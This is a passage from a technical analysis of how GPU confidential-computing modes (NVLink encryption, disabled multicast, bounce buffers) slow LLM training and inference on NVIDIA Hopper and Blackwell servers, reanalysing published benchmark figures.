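| All-reduce, NCCL | 185 | 156 | 15.7% |
| All-to-all, NCCL | 149 | 130 | 12.8% |

Transfers slowed more in the kernel tests, in which the GPU's computing cores read or wrote another GPU's memory without using the copy engines.

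The speeds in the first five rows are too high for a single link, since NVIDIA rates a B200's NVLink at 900 GB/s in each direction. They are probably sums over all 12 ordered pairs of the four GPUs. If so, a one-way read runs at about 764 GB/s per pair with confidential mode off and 673 GB/s with it on.

Asad and Grunseid report a loss of 10% for both NCCL operations, but the speeds they report imply losses of 16% for the all-reduce and 13% for the all-to-all. At those rates, NCCL loses about as much as raw transfers do, which undermines their explanation that it loses less because it overlaps successive pieces of a message and so hides some of the overhead.

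The NCCL speeds are low for links this fast. The test program, nccl-tests, ends each run with an average over all the message sizes it tried, and the paper may be reporting that average. If so, the 16% combines startup delay on small messages with lost bandwidth on large ones and would be a poor estimate of either.

Small messages fared far worse. The median time for a short write from one GPU to another rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds, a slowdown factor of 3.9. The whole effect on a transfer of n bytes is roughly

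T_on − T_off = c + n(1/B_on − 1/B_off),

where c is the fixed delay and B is the bandwidth in each mode. Putting in 10.8 microseconds for c and the per-pair read speeds for B gives these estimates for a single one-way transfer:

| Message | Off (µs) | On (µs) | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 KiB (decode, one request) | 3.7 | 14.5 | 3.9 |
| 1 MiB (decode, 64 requests) | 5.1 | 16.1 | 3.2 |
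| 128 MiB (prefill, 8,192 tokens) | 179 | 214 | 1.2 |

The fixed delay adds more time than the lost bandwidth for messages smaller than about 60 MB. On these numbers, nearly all of the added time in decode would come from the fixed delay. An all-reduce involves several transfers, so the table shows the pattern but not how long a real exchange takes.

### The fixed delay and its cause

Verma and Drean tested both GPU generations. Hopper is a useful control because it has the same confidential mode but does not encrypt NVLink.

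| Measurement | B300, NVLink encrypted | H200, NVLink in the clear |
|---|---|---|
| Time added per exchange, messages up to 1 MB | 10–15 µs | 9–13 µs |
| Share of bandwidth kept, large transfers | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Encryption can't cause the delay on the H200, because that link carries plaintext. Encryption could cause the delay on the B300 while something else causes a similar one on the H200, but a shared cause is much more likely.

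Some of the lost bandwidth has a cause other than encryption, since the H200 lost 6% without encrypting anything. If the B300 lost 6% for the same reason, encryption and the other differences between the two systems account for only about five percentage points. NVIDIA's description of near line speed looks fair for the encryption hardware, even though customers get a slower link.

Verma and Drean attribute the delay to bookkeeping that the GPU's secure firmware does for every operation between GPUs, though they can't see inside the firmware. They expect software developers to find this overhead hard to avoid.

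Part of the delay in writes between GPUs may come from slower kernel launches rather than the link itself. On the B200, confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds to a kernel launch and 10.8 microseconds to a short write between GPUs. If the test program launches a kernel for each write, the two tests may largely be timing the same delay. CUDA graphs would avoid most of a launch delay, because they remove most launches, but they would not remove a delay in the link.

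The launch explanation has problems too. Launches slow down much more on Blackwell than on Hopper, yet the delay per exchange is nearly the same on both. Asad and Grunseid also measured about 31 microseconds per launch with all eight B200s in one confidential virtual machine, compared with 15.7 on a single GPU. If every exchange included a launch that slow, Verma and Drean should have measured a delay longer than 10–15 microseconds on Blackwell.

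A result from a working server suggests that good software can avoid most of the delay, whatever its source. Asad and Grunseid split a model across eight B200s, used CUDA graphs, and sent one request at a time. The server produced 172.7 tokens per second with confidential mode off, or one about every 5.8 milliseconds, and 176.7 with it on. If just 50 exchanges per token had each taken an extra 10 microseconds, every token would have taken half a millisecond, or 9%, longer. The single-run noise of about two percentage points is too small to hide a slowdown of that size.

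Asad and Grunseid say that all-reduces during decode add no time because they run while the GPU reads its memory. This is hard to reconcile with tensor parallelism, where the next calculation usually needs the result of the all-reduce. It seems more likely that their exchanges didn't incur the full delay. Their server used a custom all-reduce and replayed it from a graph, while the unmodified vLLM server that Verma and Drean tested lost about half its speed with one request.

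The two companies therefore describe NVLink's overhead differently. Asad and Grunseid treat it as a constant delay per byte, which would slow long prompts and heavy traffic most, whereas Verma and Drean emphasise a fixed delay per exchange, which would slow a lone request most. Both effects appear in the component tests, and the balance between them probably depends on the serving software. Timing one all-reduce inside and outside a CUDA graph, in both modes and at several message sizes, would help considerably in determining that balance.

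### Losing multicast

Blackwell has a further handicap, because confidential mode prevents its switches from doing any of the addition in an all-reduce.

Without help from the switch, NCCL often arranges the GPUs in a ring. Each GPU passes a piece of the message to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the result on. Once the totals are complete, they travel round the ring again until every GPU has all of them. With N GPUs and a message of n bytes, this takes 2(N − 1) steps, and each GPU sends 2n(N − 1)/N bytes. Eight GPUs need 14 steps, and each sends 1.75n bytes.

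With multicast, each GPU needs to send the switch little more than n bytes, and the data does not have to travel around a ring of GPUs. Verma and Drean point out that this also frees the GPU's computing cores for other work, since they no longer have to do the additions.

The byte counts set an upper limit on the bandwidth loss. If the links were the only bottleneck and multicast needed exactly n bytes per GPU, going back to a ring would cut all-reduce speed by 43% on eight GPUs and by 33% on four. The step count matters more for small messages. Verma and Drean say that splitting a model across more GPUs means more exchanges per token. This is true of the steps within each ring all-reduce, which rise from 6 on four GPUs to 14 on eight, but the number of all-reduces stays the same.

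Asad and Grunseid's four-GPU tests show no sign of a loss near the ceiling. Multicast doesn't help an all-to-all, in which every GPU sends different data to every other, so that test gives a rough baseline for the other overheads. The all-reduce lost only three percentage points more than the all-to-all. NCCL may have made little use of multicast even with confidential mode off, or averaging over many message sizes may hide the difference. NCCL has a setting that disables multicast, so a third run with both confidential mode and multicast off would separate the effect of losing multicast from the other overheads, but neither company reports one.

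The substitute for multicast depends on the software. Verma and Drean describe NCCL falling back to rings or trees of direct transfers between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid's server used SGLang's own all-reduce kernel, which worked in confidential mode without a change of algorithm.

The lack of multicast in confidential mode can also slow a server by disabling kernels that hardly use it. Serving programs often fuse an all-reduce with the normalisation step that follows it, so that one kernel does both. One widely used version of this fused kernel requests a multicast workspace when it starts. In confidential mode the request fails, and the server falls back to separate, slower kernels. NVIDIA's patch for SGLang gives the fused kernel ordinary shared GPU memory instead, which restores the fusion but not multicast. Verma and Drean advise other developers to rewrite their kernels in the same way.

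The slowdown attributed to NVLink encryption in a benchmark of stock software on Blackwell may therefore have three causes: the encryption itself, the loss of addition in the switch, and fused kernels that no longer run. Developers can fix the kernels. The switch cannot do the addition because NVIDIA chose to leave it outside the trusted boundary, so that loss would remain even if encryption took no time.

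### Links between servers

All of these tests used GPUs in a single server. GPUs in different servers normally exchange data through network cards using GPUDirect RDMA. This lets a card read and write GPU memory without involving the CPU. Asad and Grunseid write that confidential mode blocks this feature. The data must instead go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other CPU, and then to the other GPU, with bounce buffers at both ends.

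The single-server tests didn't measure the slowdown in network traffic between servers, but it could be large. A 400-gigabit network card can carry 50 GB/s, while the protected path between CPU and GPU carried only about 10 GB/s in many of the single-context tests. More contexts would raise that rate but require more CPU work. The TDISP protocol could eventually bring both the GPU and the network card inside the trusted boundary and restore the direct route between them, if the platform supports it for both devices. Until then, a training run spread over many servers may lose more speed on the network than on NVLink.

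## Inference benchmarks on Hopper GPUs

An inference benchmark runs a complete language-model server with confidential mode off and then on. It therefore measures the combined delay from kernel launches and data copies, except for any delay that overlaps with the server's other work. Researchers have published at least six such benchmarks of single Hopper GPUs, with throughput losses from about zero to 41%.

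### The "below 7%" figure

*Confidential Computing on nVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the most often quoted figure, an overhead "below 7%" for typical queries. Three of its five authors worked at Phala. The team tested an H100 NVL, a PCIe version of the H100, with an AMD processor, and an H200 NVL with an Intel processor. Both servers ran vLLM 0.5.4 and answered prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations.

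The 7% figure fits only the H100. An early version of the paper by Zhu and colleagues, from September 2024, named only that GPU in its title. The October 2024 revision includes the H200, on which the smallest model lost 8.84% of its throughput, compared with 6.85% on the H100. The average overhead is "less than 9%" in the revised results section but "below 7%" in the abstract, probably because the abstract covers only the H100 results. Phala's web page for the paper also advertises "Under 7% overhead".

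Both percentages come from a server handling one request at a time. Converting the reported speeds into time per token shows how much delay confidential mode added.

| GPU and model | Off (ms per token) | On (ms per token) | Added (ms) | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, Llama-3.1-8B | 7.56 | 8.11 | 0.56 | 6.8% |
| H100, Phi-3-14B | 14.33 | 15.02 | 0.69 | 4.6% |
| H100, Llama-3.1-70B | 403.4 | 402.9 | −0.5 | −0.1% |
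| H200, Llama-3.1-8B | 7.53 | 8.26 | 0.73 | 8.8% |
| H200, Phi-3-14B | 13.70 | 14.61 | 0.91 | 6.2% |
| H200, Llama-3.1-70B | 239.5 | 245.1 | 5.6 | 2.3% |

Increasing the model size from 8 to 14 billion parameters nearly doubled the time per token but raised the added delay by only a quarter. Most of the added delay therefore does not depend on model size, and the percentage overhead falls mainly because each token takes longer to produce.

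The claim that confidential computing adds almost no overhead for large models is based on the 70-billion-parameter model. To fit it on one GPU, Zhu and colleagues compressed its weights to 4 bits each, and the H100 then produced only 2.5 tokens per second, less than half the roughly six they consider necessary for comfortable reading. The compressed weights take up about 35 GB, and this H100 can read 3.9 TB of memory per second, so memory speed alone would allow a token every 9 milliseconds. The server took 403 milliseconds, 45 times as long. A fixed delay of 0.7 milliseconds adds less than 0.2% to a 403-millisecond step, but it would reduce throughput by about 7% in a 9-millisecond one.

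The H200 result for the same model fits a fixed delay less well. Its 5.6 milliseconds may come from extra kernel launches in the 4-bit software or may be noise.

The headline figure also excludes time to first token, which rose by 18–26% on the two smaller models, for example from 24.2 to 28.8 milliseconds for the 8B model on the H100. When the server could batch many requests, the two models lost 2–3% of throughput on the H100 and 7–8% on the H200. Longer conversations made less difference than Zhu and colleagues suggest. The 8B model's loss on the H100 fell from 7.2% for short conversations to 6.7% for long ones, and the 14B model's loss on the H200 rose slightly.

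The paper's "inter-token latency" column is mislabelled. It lists 1.55 seconds for a server that produced 132 tokens per second. This is probably the time to decode a whole answer of about 200 tokens.

### The same delay on faster servers

If the delay is fixed, a faster server should lose a larger share of its output. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful comparison because it also tested Llama-3.1-8B on an H200 NVL with Intel TDX. Its tests used 8-bit weights and TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's optimised inference software, with a 128-token prompt and a 128-token answer per request.

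The reported throughput overhead fell from 62.8% to 35.0% as the batch size, the number of requests the GPU processes together, rose from 1 to 64. These percentages are consistent with the reported increase in time between tokens, at most 73.9%, if they are relative to the speed with confidential computing on. In that case, the losses relative to normal speed are 39% and 26%. The reported percentages can't themselves be losses relative to normal speed, because a 62.8% loss would increase the time between tokens by about 170%.

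That is still far above the 8.8% that Zhu and colleagues found for this model and GPU. The faster baseline explains much of the difference. Reading 8 GB of weights takes at least 1.7 milliseconds on an H200, and adding the earlier 0.73-millisecond delay to such a step would reduce throughput by 30%. Real servers take longer per step, so the same delay would slow them by less, and the TensorRT-LLM server must also have had a longer delay per token. Schambach and colleagues attribute the slowdown to copies through bounce buffers, but they didn't profile those copies.

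The paper also claims "negligible overhead", meaning the overhead that its own security software adds to a server already running in confidential mode.

*Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) measured the slowdown from confidential computing on an H100 in Microsoft's Azure cloud for models of different sizes. With 4 to 16 requests per batch, the slowdown was about 28.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 4.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the average slowdown over all batch sizes was 0.3%.

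If the delay per step were constant, the overhead would fall more gradually with model size than it did. Assuming step time grows in proportion to model size, a 4.6% overhead at 8 billion parameters implies about 12% at 3 billion and 1% at 32 billion. The steeper measured decline makes sense if the large model's longer kernels hide the slow launches.

Biderman and colleagues also found that overhead rose significantly at batch sizes of 32 and above, the opposite of the usual pattern. They don't identify a cause. One possible cause is copying the logits (the model's scores for every possible next token), which they list among the data crossing between GPU and CPU. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per score, 64 requests produce about 19 MB of logits per step. At the 3 GB/s that Yang and colleagues measured on an H100, copying them would take more than 6 milliseconds. Servers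 that choose the next token on the GPU don't need this copy.

### Swapping models

All of these tests kept the model in GPU memory. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), by Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues at the University of Murcia and IBM, studied a server that repeatedly swaps models. The server used one H100 with 80 GB of memory and held one of three models at a time, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a request for a different model could force a swap. Each run lasted 20 minutes, with 50-token answers and deadlines of 40, 60 or 80 seconds.

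Throughput was 45–70% higher in normal mode. Since 1 − 1/1.45 = 0.31 and 1 − 1/1.70 = 0.41, confidential mode lost 31–41% of normal throughput. Requests also missed more deadlines:

| Deadline | Met, normal mode | Met, confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 70% | 50% |
| 60 seconds | 85% | 70% |
| 80 seconds | Over 90% | Over 90% |

The performance loss came from loading models. Once a model was loaded, the server processed requests equally fast in confidential and normal modes. Even in normal mode, the GPU spent less than half its time on inference and most of the rest loading models. Unloading took a hundredth of a second or less.

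Confidential mode slows model swapping badly because each swap sends a whole model over the slowest part of the confidential path. Copying the smallest of the three models, which occupies 16 GB, takes more than 5 seconds at 3 GB/s, but about 0.3 seconds at the 55 GB/s of an ordinary H200. Real loading times differ by less because both modes also spend time reading files and preparing memory. A 50-token answer takes about 0.4 seconds at the speeds Zhu and colleagues measured, so one confidential load can take as long as a dozen answers. The GPU can't start running the new model until it has loaded.

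*PipeLLM* (2024) likewise identifies the encryption of swapped memory as the main bottleneck on an H100. Encrypting in advance is difficult because each message uses a counter, so software would have to predict both which data the GPU will need and the exact order.

A cloud service that offers hundreds of rarely used models may incur this loading overhead all day, instead of only at start-up. The three models in this experiment total 60 GB and could have shared the 80 GB GPU, with less room for batches, so part of the measured loss comes from holding only one model at a time.

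### Throughput, latency and price

A model can also run entirely on a confidential CPU instead of a confidential GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) compares the two. Intel provided the ETH Zurich team with hardware and other support.

The GPU tests ran Llama 2 7B on vLLM 0.8.5, using two rented Azure machines of the same type, one ordinary and one confidential, each with an H100 NVL and an AMD processor. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 4.4% to 7.5%, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer prompts. Because the machines were rented separately, small differences between them may have affected the result.

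On Intel CPUs without a GPU, the protections lowered throughput by less than 10% and raised latency by up to 20%. The study gives no separate latency overhead for the GPU. The CPU results depended heavily on configuration. TDX overhead was 12–24% when the model was spread over two processors, and a memory setting called sub-NUMA clustering increased the overhead from about 5% to 42%.

Chrapek and colleagues calculated the cost per million tokens, using Google Cloud's spot rates for the CPU machines. With one request at a time, the confidential GPU cost up to 100% more per token than the confidential CPU, because a GPU costs much more per hour and a single request leaves most of it idle. At a batch size of 128, the costs were equal. Longer prompts also lowered the GPU's relative cost. At a batch size of 4, doubling the prompt length moved the GPU from 86% more expensive than the CPU to about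 10% cheaper.

This compares two kinds of confidential machine, so it doesn't show the price premium for confidential mode itself. That premium depends on both speed and hourly rate. If a provider charges the same hourly rate for ordinary and confidential GPUs, speed losses of 4.4–7.5% raise the price per token by 4.6–8.1%. Any surcharge for the confidential machine would raise it further.

### An overloaded cloud server

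In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Mozilla researchers Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested a setup that an ordinary customer can rent, a Google Cloud machine with one 80 GB H100 and 26 virtual CPU cores. They don't name the inference software.

In their main test, requests arrived at a fixed rate.

| Model | Requests per second | Tokens per second, off | Tokens per second, on | Reported gap | Throughput loss |
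|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10 | 1,458.65 | 1,239.26 | 17.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 | 993.80 | 820.31 | 21.1% | 17.5% |

Wang and colleagues divide the difference by the confidential speed, so their gaps equal the share of extra GPUs needed, not the throughput loss.

Mistral's average TTFT was 279.56 in normal mode and 340.64 in confidential mode. The paper labels these values as seconds but uses milliseconds for its other test, and it doesn't explain the difference. The other results support seconds, even though that means waiting nearly five minutes for the first token in normal mode. The rest of each normal-mode Mistral answer took another 35 seconds at 28.5 tokens per second, which is almost exactly 1,000 tokens. The same calculation gives about 1,000 tokens for Qwen and for both confidential runs. If the unit were milliseconds, each answer would contain only about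 one token.

Answers of that length also explain the long wait. At 1,459 tokens per second, the server could complete about 1.5 requests per second, but 10 were arriving. Nearly all of the TTFT was therefore time in a queue. If n requests arrive at a rate λ and the server completes them at a lower rate μ, the average wait is roughly

(n/2)(1/μ − 1/λ).

With the measured rates, this formula predicts that confidential mode lengthens the wait by 21% for Mistral and 26% for Qwen. The reported increases in TTFT were 21.8% and 27.8%. Lower throughput explains almost all of these increases, so they would be poor estimates of the extra time needed to process a prompt.

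A second test kept a fixed number of requests in progress, starting a new one whenever another finished. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 10–17% across both models. The Qwen server reached its limit earlier in confidential mode, at 0.84 requests per second with 32 in progress. In normal mode it completed 0.97 per second with 32 in progress and 1.01 with 40, so the loss grew from 13% to 17%.

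Near such a limit, a moderate loss of throughput can greatly increase waiting time. With 32 Qwen requests in progress, median TTFT was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds in normal mode. With 40 or 50 requests, when both servers were full, the difference was only 9.7%. An operator who planned capacity from a lightly loaded test could miss this jump. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity as a starting point.

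These benchmarks also don't include tail latencies, such as the time within which 99% of requests finish. Averages and medians can hide long delays for a minority of users, and those delays often determine how many GPUs a service needs.

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so it does less arithmetic per token than the other model. If size is measured that way, Qwen's higher loss is consistent with the finding that larger models lose less.

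### Why the losses differ so much

The table gives the results of all six studies in the same unit. Biderman and colleagues don't specify the base of their "slowdown", so their entries allow for both readings.

| Study | GPU | CPU | Software | Model and load | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 | AMD | vLLM 0.5.4 | 8B, one request | 6.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues | H200 | Intel | vLLM 0.5.4 | 8B, one request | 8.8% |
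| Zhu and colleagues | H100, H200 | AMD, Intel | vLLM 0.5.4 | 70B in 4 bits, one request | about 0%, 2.3% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | AMD | vLLM 0.8.5 | 7B, various batches | 4.4–7.5% |
| Biderman and colleagues | H100 | AMD | Not named | 3B, batches of 4–16 | 22–29% |
| Biderman and colleagues | H100 | AMD | Not named | 8B, batches of 4–16 | 4–5% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Intel | Not named | 7B, overloaded | 15.0% |
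| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Intel | Not named | 30B mixture of experts, overloaded | 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | Intel | TensorRT-LLM 0.17 | 8B in 8 bits, batches of 1–64 | 26–39% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100 | Not named | PyTorch 2.4 | Three models, swapped | 31–41% |

The last row differs because its workload has the server move gigabytes between CPU and GPU, instead of a few kilobytes per step. In the other rows, the loss depends mostly on the length of a decode step. Small models, compressed weights and fast software all shorten the step, so the same delay causes a larger percentage loss. A newer version of the software doesn't necessarily increase the loss, however, since vLLM 0.8.5 had about the same loss as 0.5.4.

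More load usually lengthens each step and reduces the percentage loss, but the Mozilla results show that the delay from confidential mode can grow too. The average time per token rose by 4.6 milliseconds for Mistral and 2.9 for Qwen, several times the delay that Zhu and colleagues found with one request. More requests require more scheduling on the CPU, and confidential mode may expose more of that work. This is only a guess without a profile or the name of the software.

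The CPU may also affect the performance loss. For models of 7 billion parameters or more that stayed in GPU memory, every loss above 10% was measured on an Intel server, and every AMD result was below 8%. Yang and colleagues traced part of the slower kernel launch to calls that Intel's TDX adds, which could help explain the pattern. But the Intel servers with the largest losses also ran different software under different loads. Testing the same GPU, model and software in both an AMD and an Intel server would separate these effects, but none of the six studies did this.

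## Inference benchmarks on Blackwell GPUs

NVIDIA, Confidential.ai, Phala and Tinfoil have published serving benchmarks for Blackwell GPUs, with throughput losses from about zero to 59%. The table gives their main results. "Patched" means the serving software includes changes for confidential mode, and "stock" means it does not.

| Study | Model and GPUs | Software | Requests at once | Prompt / answer tokens | Throughput loss |
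|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5-397B, B300s | SGLang, patched | 4–256 | 1,024 / 1,024 | 2.0–7.5% |
| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5-397B, B300s | SGLang, patched | 4–256 | 8,192 / 1,024 | 1.0–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s | SGLang, patched | 32 | 1,024 / 256 | 14.4% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s | SGLang, patched | 32 | 1,024 / 2,048 | 2.8–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, four B200s | SGLang, patched | 32 | 1,024 / 2,048 | 1.5% |
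| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3-8B, one B200 | SGLang, stock | 16–64 | Not stated | 34–39% |
| Yin and Wang | Gemma-4-31B, one B300 | vLLM, stock | 128 | Not stated | 14.2% |
| Yin and Wang | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, one B300 | vLLM, stock | Not stated | Not stated | 27.6% |
| Yin and Wang | GLM-4.7-Flash, one B300 | Not stated | Various | Not stated | 23–59% |
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, one B300 | vLLM, stock | 8 | 128 / 128 | 22% |
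| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, one B300 | vLLM, stock | 8 | 8,192 / 512 | 11% |
| Verma and Drean | Kimi K2.6, eight B300s | vLLM, stock | 1 | Short prompts | 48% |
| Verma and Drean | Kimi K2.6, eight B300s | vLLM, stock | 32 | Long prompts | 30% |

### NVIDIA's test and its baseline

NVIDIA tested Qwen3.5-397B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token. Every answer was 1,024 tokens long.

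| Requests at once | Loss, 1,024-token prompts | Loss, 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Across the 14 settings, the median performance loss from confidential inference was 3.5%. Only two settings kept 98% or more of normal performance, although NVIDIA's headline figure is "up to 98%". An operator who expects short prompts and moderate load should plan for a loss of 5–8%.

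NVIDIA says it presents TTFT results but gives none. It also doesn't mention repeat runs, the number of GPUs, or how it split the model among them. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 397 GB, more than one B300 can hold, so the server must have used at least two.

NVIDIA discloses that it ran the baseline without symmetric memory, an SGLang option that can speed up communication between GPUs. The option places a shared buffer at the same virtual address on every GPU, which lets the NCCL library use faster all-reduce kernels. NVIDIA's *Enabling Fast Inference and Resilient Training with NCCL 2.27* reports up to 2.5 times the performance for small and medium messages on eight-GPU systems.

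Leaving symmetric memory off probably understates the performance loss from confidential mode, because some of the faster kernels use multicast, which confidential mode disables. If communication between GPUs takes 10% of a normal decode step and symmetric memory makes it 2.5 times as fast, the normal step becomes 6% shorter. If the confidential server gains nothing, a measured loss of 3.5% becomes 9.3%.

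The true difference is probably smaller. According to NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.27.3*, the new kernels also support direct transfers between GPUs, so a confidential server may get part of the gain. SGLang can also use its own all-reduce in place of NCCL's. NVIDIA's comparison applies to an operator who never turns on symmetric memory, but it doesn't compare confidential mode with the fastest normal server. A third run, with confidential mode off and symmetric memory on, would provide that comparison.

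gentic.news' *Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported* reports a much larger performance loss for the same model and serving program. The article is AI-generated and based on a bug report from the cloud company Verda. It attributes the regression to the loss of multicast, which is unlikely to be the whole cause because all-reduces take up only part of each step. Blocking copies and disabled fused kernels, which NVIDIA's patches address, could account for much of the rest.

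### Short answers and heavy load

Asad and Grunseid varied load and length separately, using MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active per token. With 32 concurrent requests and 1,024-token prompts, the performance loss on eight B200s fell from 14.4% for 256-token answers to 1.1% for 2,048-token answers.

The 1.1% comes from a single run in each mode. Asad and Grunseid later ran the same setting five times in each mode, in two separate sessions, and the median losses were 3.6% and 2.8%, so about 3% is the better estimate.

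The average interval between finished answers is the answer length divided by the throughput. Confidential mode lengthens this interval by nearly the same amount regardless of answer length.

| Answer length | Normal interval (ms) | Added in confidential mode (ms) | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 151 | 25 | 14.4% |
| 512 | 223 | 25 | 10.1% |
| 1,024 | 401 | 30 | 7.0% |
| 2,048, first session | 792 | 30 | 3.6% |
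| 2,048, second session | 793 | 23 | 2.8% |

On this patched server, most of the overhead is added per request and very little per token. Asad and Grunseid attribute the per-request overhead to encrypted all-reduces during prefill, but their other results make that doubtful. In a separate series with 1,024-token answers, confidential mode added 22 milliseconds per answer for 1,024-token prompts and 17 for 4,096-token prompts. The longer prompts send four times as much data between GPUs, so if the all-reduces were responsible, the overhead should have risen to about 90 milliseconds. Noise in a single run is about 9 milliseconds, too little to hide such an increase.

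A fixed amount of work per request fits better, possibly the kernel launches during prefill. At about 31 microseconds per launch on eight GPUs, roughly 800 launches would take 25 milliseconds. Asad and Grunseid didn't count the launches in prefill, so this is only a guess.

A fixed delay per request would also explain why the loss on this server rose with load. Loss is usually expected to fall with load because all requests in a batch share any delay that occurs once per decode step. A per-request delay isn't shared, so it takes up a larger fraction of the shorter time a busy server has for each answer. The last column below assumes that confidential mode adds 25 milliseconds per answer at every load.

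| Requests at once | Measured loss | Loss predicted from 25 ms per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4% | 0.2% |
| 8 | −0.4% | 1.1% |
| 16 | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| 32 | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| 64 | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| 128 | 5.4% | 6.9% |

Every prediction is within about three percentage points of the measured loss. Asad and Grunseid attribute the same rise to a growing share of encrypted traffic, which is also possible. The losses NVIDIA reported for short prompts also rose with load, up to 128 requests, and may have the same cause.

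### Long prompts and models split across GPUs

Longer prompts had opposite effects in two further tests by Asad and Grunseid. Both tests ran 32 concurrent requests with 256-token answers. The MiniMax server had four GPUs and split each attention layer across two of them. The Qwen3.5-397B server had eight GPUs and no tensor parallelism. Each GPU handled attention for its own requests, and the server split only the experts across GPUs.

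| Prompt length | MiniMax, split attention: loss | Added per answer (ms) | Qwen, whole attention: loss | Added per answer (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 9.0% | 23 | 11.1% | 37 |
| 8k | 12.6% | 41 | 8.3% | 34 |
| 16k | 11.4% | 47 | 2.2% | 15 |
| 32k | 14.5% | 96 | 1.9% | 25 |

With split attention, the added time grew fourfold as the prompt grew eightfold, as expected if encrypted traffic causes part of it. Without the split, the added time didn't grow, so it became a smaller share of a longer job. The two tests also differ in model, number format and GPU count, although Asad and Grunseid write that only the way of splitting the model differs.

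Asad and Grunseid measured no loss in the configuration they recommend, with tensor parallelism across eight GPUs, a 32,768-token prompt and a 2,048-token answer. This result doesn't fit the others, because an extra 96 milliseconds per answer would have caused a loss of about 5%. The configuration overlaps CPU scheduling with GPU work and uses CUDA graphs during prefill, both of which were off in the two tests above. Operators with long prompts would benefit from measuring their own setup before giving up tensor parallelism.

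Splitting a model over fewer GPUs also reduced the loss. For MiniMax, the five-run median was 1.5% on four GPUs, compared with about 3% on eight. On stock vLLM, Verma and Drean found much larger differences for Kimi K2.6:

| Requests at once | Loss, four GPUs | Loss, eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 54% |
| 4 | 36% | 57% |
| 128 | 27% | 32% |

How GPUs are divided among copies of a model can affect throughput more than confidential mode does. Two confidential four-GPU copies of MiniMax, each with 32 requests, would together produce about 4,840 tokens per second. One eight-GPU copy with 64 requests produced 3,943 in confidential mode and 4,170 without it. Switching from one eight-GPU copy without confidential mode to two four-GPU copies with it would therefore raise throughput by 16%. The same split would also help a server that doesn't use confidential mode. It works only for models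 that fit on four GPUs, and MiniMax has few active parameters, so the extra GPUs add little speed.

### Delays in stock vLLM

On stock vLLM, the delay in each decode step matters more than the delay in each request. For Gemma 4 31B with eight concurrent requests, Verma and Drean measured a 22% throughput loss with 128-token prompts and answers, and 11% with 8,192-token prompts and 512-token answers. Dividing the number of concurrent requests by the throughput without confidential mode gives an average step time, including a share of prefill, of 14.1 milliseconds in the first test and 29.4 in the second. Confidential mode added 4.0 milliseconds per step in the first test and 3.6 in the second. The percentage loss halved because each step already took about twice as long in the second test.

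Such a delay normally causes a smaller percentage loss under heavier load. When Yin and Wang increased the number of simultaneous requests for Qwen3.6-27B from 128 to 512, the loss fell from 22% to 17%. In Verma and Drean's tests of Kimi K2.6, the loss fell from 48% with one request to 30% with 32, although the larger batches also had longer prompts.

Confidential mode reduced throughput more for mixture-of-experts models than for dense ones, which use all their parameters for every token. Yin and Wang measured a loss of 14.2% for the dense Gemma-4-31B and 27.6% for Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model that activates about 4 billion parameters per token. They say that routing tokens to experts adds small transfers between CPU and GPU. The paper reports 128 simultaneous requests only for the dense model. If the mixture-of-experts server also handled 128, confidential mode added 9.0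 milliseconds to the dense model's normal 54-millisecond step and 8.8 milliseconds to the other model's normal 23-millisecond step. The similar delay would then be a larger share of the shorter step, which would explain the whole difference without extra transfers.

Yin and Wang's abstract reports throughput losses of 13–27%, but some of their results are worse. DeepSeek V4 Flash slowed by a factor of 1.56–1.69, a loss of 36–41%. GLM-4.7-Flash slowed by a factor of 1.30–2.42, a loss of 23–59%. Its largest slowdown occurred with a single request and heavy use of speculative decoding.

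In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass. This speeds up answers when most predictions are right, but it often adds exchanges between the CPU and GPU. In Verma and Drean's tests on a single Blackwell GPU, speculative decoding raised the overhead of confidential computing from 21–26% to about 70%.

Speculative decoding may still be worth using in confidential mode. If those percentages are increases in time per token, confidential mode reduces the speedup from speculative decoding by about 27%. A technique that makes a normal server twice as fast would make a confidential one about 1.5 times as fast, but one that makes a normal server less than about 1.4 times as fast would slow a confidential one down.

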